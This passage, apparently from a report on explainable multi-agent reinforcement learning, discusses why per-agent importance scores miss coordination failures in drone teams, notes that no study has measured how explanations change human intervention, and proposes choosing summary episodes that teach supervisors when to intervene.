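| Drone 1 moves | 5 | 10 |

While both drones stay, neither can change the result by moving alone, so this moment has zero importance for each of them. Software that scored the drones separately would leave the moment out of the summary, even though the team is losing half of its possible return. Scoring joint actions would reveal the problem for two drones, but 20 drones with five actions each have about 95 trillion joint actions, so designers would have to compare a few sensible group orders instead.

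A limited search of preprints up to October 2026 found no study that measured how people intervene in a learned team policy with and without explanations. Each of the nearest studies lacks part of this design. Boggess and colleagues tested their task-order summaries only by asking people questions about the team. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) asked people to judge written explanations of a two-agent rescue team and predict the agents' next moves. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) showed no explanation to a control group of 33 of its 70 participants, but it asked participants to identify the causes of a single agent's failures.

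Designers could already choose episodes for team summaries by how well they teach when to intervene. They could continue simulated missions with and without a group order, as in the test suggested earlier for displays, and label the moments at which the order helped. They could then find the few episodes that best teach a program to recognise those moments. The aim would be to predict whether intervening would help, rather than what an agent will do, as in Score 3. People may not learn from five clips as a program does, and the bias towards collisions suggests that they would overlook less obvious failures of coordination. A test with supervisors would therefore need a group that sees no summary, and enough trouble-free missions to count false alarms.
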